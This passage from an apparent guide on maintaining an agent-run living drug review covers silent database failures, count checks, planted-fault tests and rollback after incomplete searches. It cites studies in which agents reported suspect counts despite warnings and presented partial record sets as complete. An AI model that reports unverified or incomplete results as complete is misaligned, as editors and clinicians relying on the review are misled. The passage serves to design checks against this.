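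The alarm also needs its own way to reach people. During the nine-hour outage in Wu's system, one program filtered out alerts because it was night, another wrote a warning only to a log, and a third reported a successful restart without checking whether the system worked. If the drug review's alarm used the same email account as the harness, one expired password could stop both, so a text message sent through a different company is safer.

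### "Nothing new" and "search failed"

An empty search result can mean that nobody published anything relevant or that the search didn't work. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) gives an example from a commercial database of people. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 results. The same search for "vice_president" returned none because the database didn't use that term, yet both responses reported success.

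Research databases can also fail without raising an alarm. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public databases in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* and found that 11 gave a wrong result without warning after at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, in one case 691 times too high. Of the 14 they could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without an error. An agent may then report the first 1,000 of 10,000 records as the complete set, an example from *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026).

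Dip and colleagues catch ignored filters by checking that the parts of a search add up to the total. Suppose a search for the drug finds 640 papers, of which 50 entered the database in the past week and 590 earlier. If the database ignores the date filter, the search for each period returns all 640 papers, and the harness flags the error because the two counts add up to 1,280.

The check misses a term that the database doesn't recognise, because zero matches and 640 non-matches also add up to 640. The harness can test for this by running the same query for an earlier week and checking whether it returns a paper already in the record.

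Warning the agent about a failed check hardly helps. In tests of seven open models, agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a hidden fault, and in 70.1% when they received a warning. Many mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. Allowing them to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, though one model still got 59% wrong. When the harness withheld the suspect number, the average rate of wrong answers fell to 1.7%. These figures come from faults that the check was designed to catch. In tests on nine real databases, with one wrong filter name in the instructions, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%.

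The drug review's harness, not the lead agent, should therefore decide which of these results to report:

- **Nothing new:** every database answered, the number of records matches the reported total, the known paper turned up, and the screening agent found nothing relevant.
- **Search incomplete:** some databases passed these checks and others didn't. The report names the ones that didn't.
- **Search failed:** no database passed.

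Only a complete search should move the date of the last successful search forward.

### Breaking things on purpose

A check that has never raised an alarm may be broken. Wu discovered that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and passing every time. Wu found them by deliberately creating the problem that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing that the check still passed.

For the drug review, the deputy could cause one of the six planted faults each month, so each comes up twice a year. The test should use the normal alarm route and count as passed only if a message explaining what went wrong reaches a person's phone. The editor shouldn't know the date. After each test, the harness should compare the live record with the copy from before the test to check that no planted error remains.

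### Someone who reads the review

Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's output as a user, with no programming allowed. The drug review's editor spends the full two hours on proposed changes and unchanged claims, and knows the record too well to notice what would confuse a reader. The deputy, or a doctor who uses the review, could instead read the published version for half an hour a month. At the editor's rate of $120 an hour, this would cost $60 a month.

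Even without a long checklist, the reader might notice that the review cites nothing from the past two months, that a conclusion is worded more confidently than before although there has been no new trial, or that the weekly report has listed exactly 25 papers six times in a row.

### Recovering from a bad run

Suppose the reader does notice those six reports of 25 papers. They occurred because a database had started to limit each page of results to 25 records, and the search program fetched only the first page. The count check would have detected this, but nobody had switched it on for that database.

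The editor first pauses the agents and the publishing program, so the problem doesn't grow while people investigate. The separate program that checks for retractions can keep running.

Next, the editor must find the first bad run, which may be earlier than the first visible symptom. In this case, an ordinary program can repeat each week's saved query, request every page, and compare the results with the log. If the fault is harder to measure, the editor can test the record from halfway through the suspect period, then keep halving the part that remains. Four tests are enough to find the first bad run in 16 weeks, provided that every run after it is also bad.

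The editor then restores a copy of the record from just before the first bad run and leaves the live record in place. The agents use the copy to repeat the six weeks of runs with the repaired search. The incomplete searches missed about 150 papers, of which about 15 should be relevant. At the usual rate, these lead to 36 extra changes, which take the editor three hours at five minutes each.

The roughly 36 changes from the original six weeks also need review, because the agents based them on half the evidence. Code can compare the two versions and show the editor only the claims that differ. The agents then recheck the other claims, ratings and notes that, according to the log, relied on those claims. Only 27 of the works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any rollback, and some of these can restore a stored fact but can't undo anything outside the system.

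Before restarting, the editor should have the cause fixed everywhere it might occur. Wu repaired a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight other places. For the drug review, this means checking the page limits of every database and adding the case to the monthly tests.

Readers shouldn't have to wait for all of this if the missing papers could affect treatment. The editor can put a warning on the affected claims on the first day, with the dates of the incomplete searches. After the recheck, a correction should show the old and new wording of each changed claim. The editor should send it to subscribers and to any guideline authors known to have used the review. If no claim changed, the editor need only post a short notice that the searches for those six weeks were incomplete and that the agents have repeated them.
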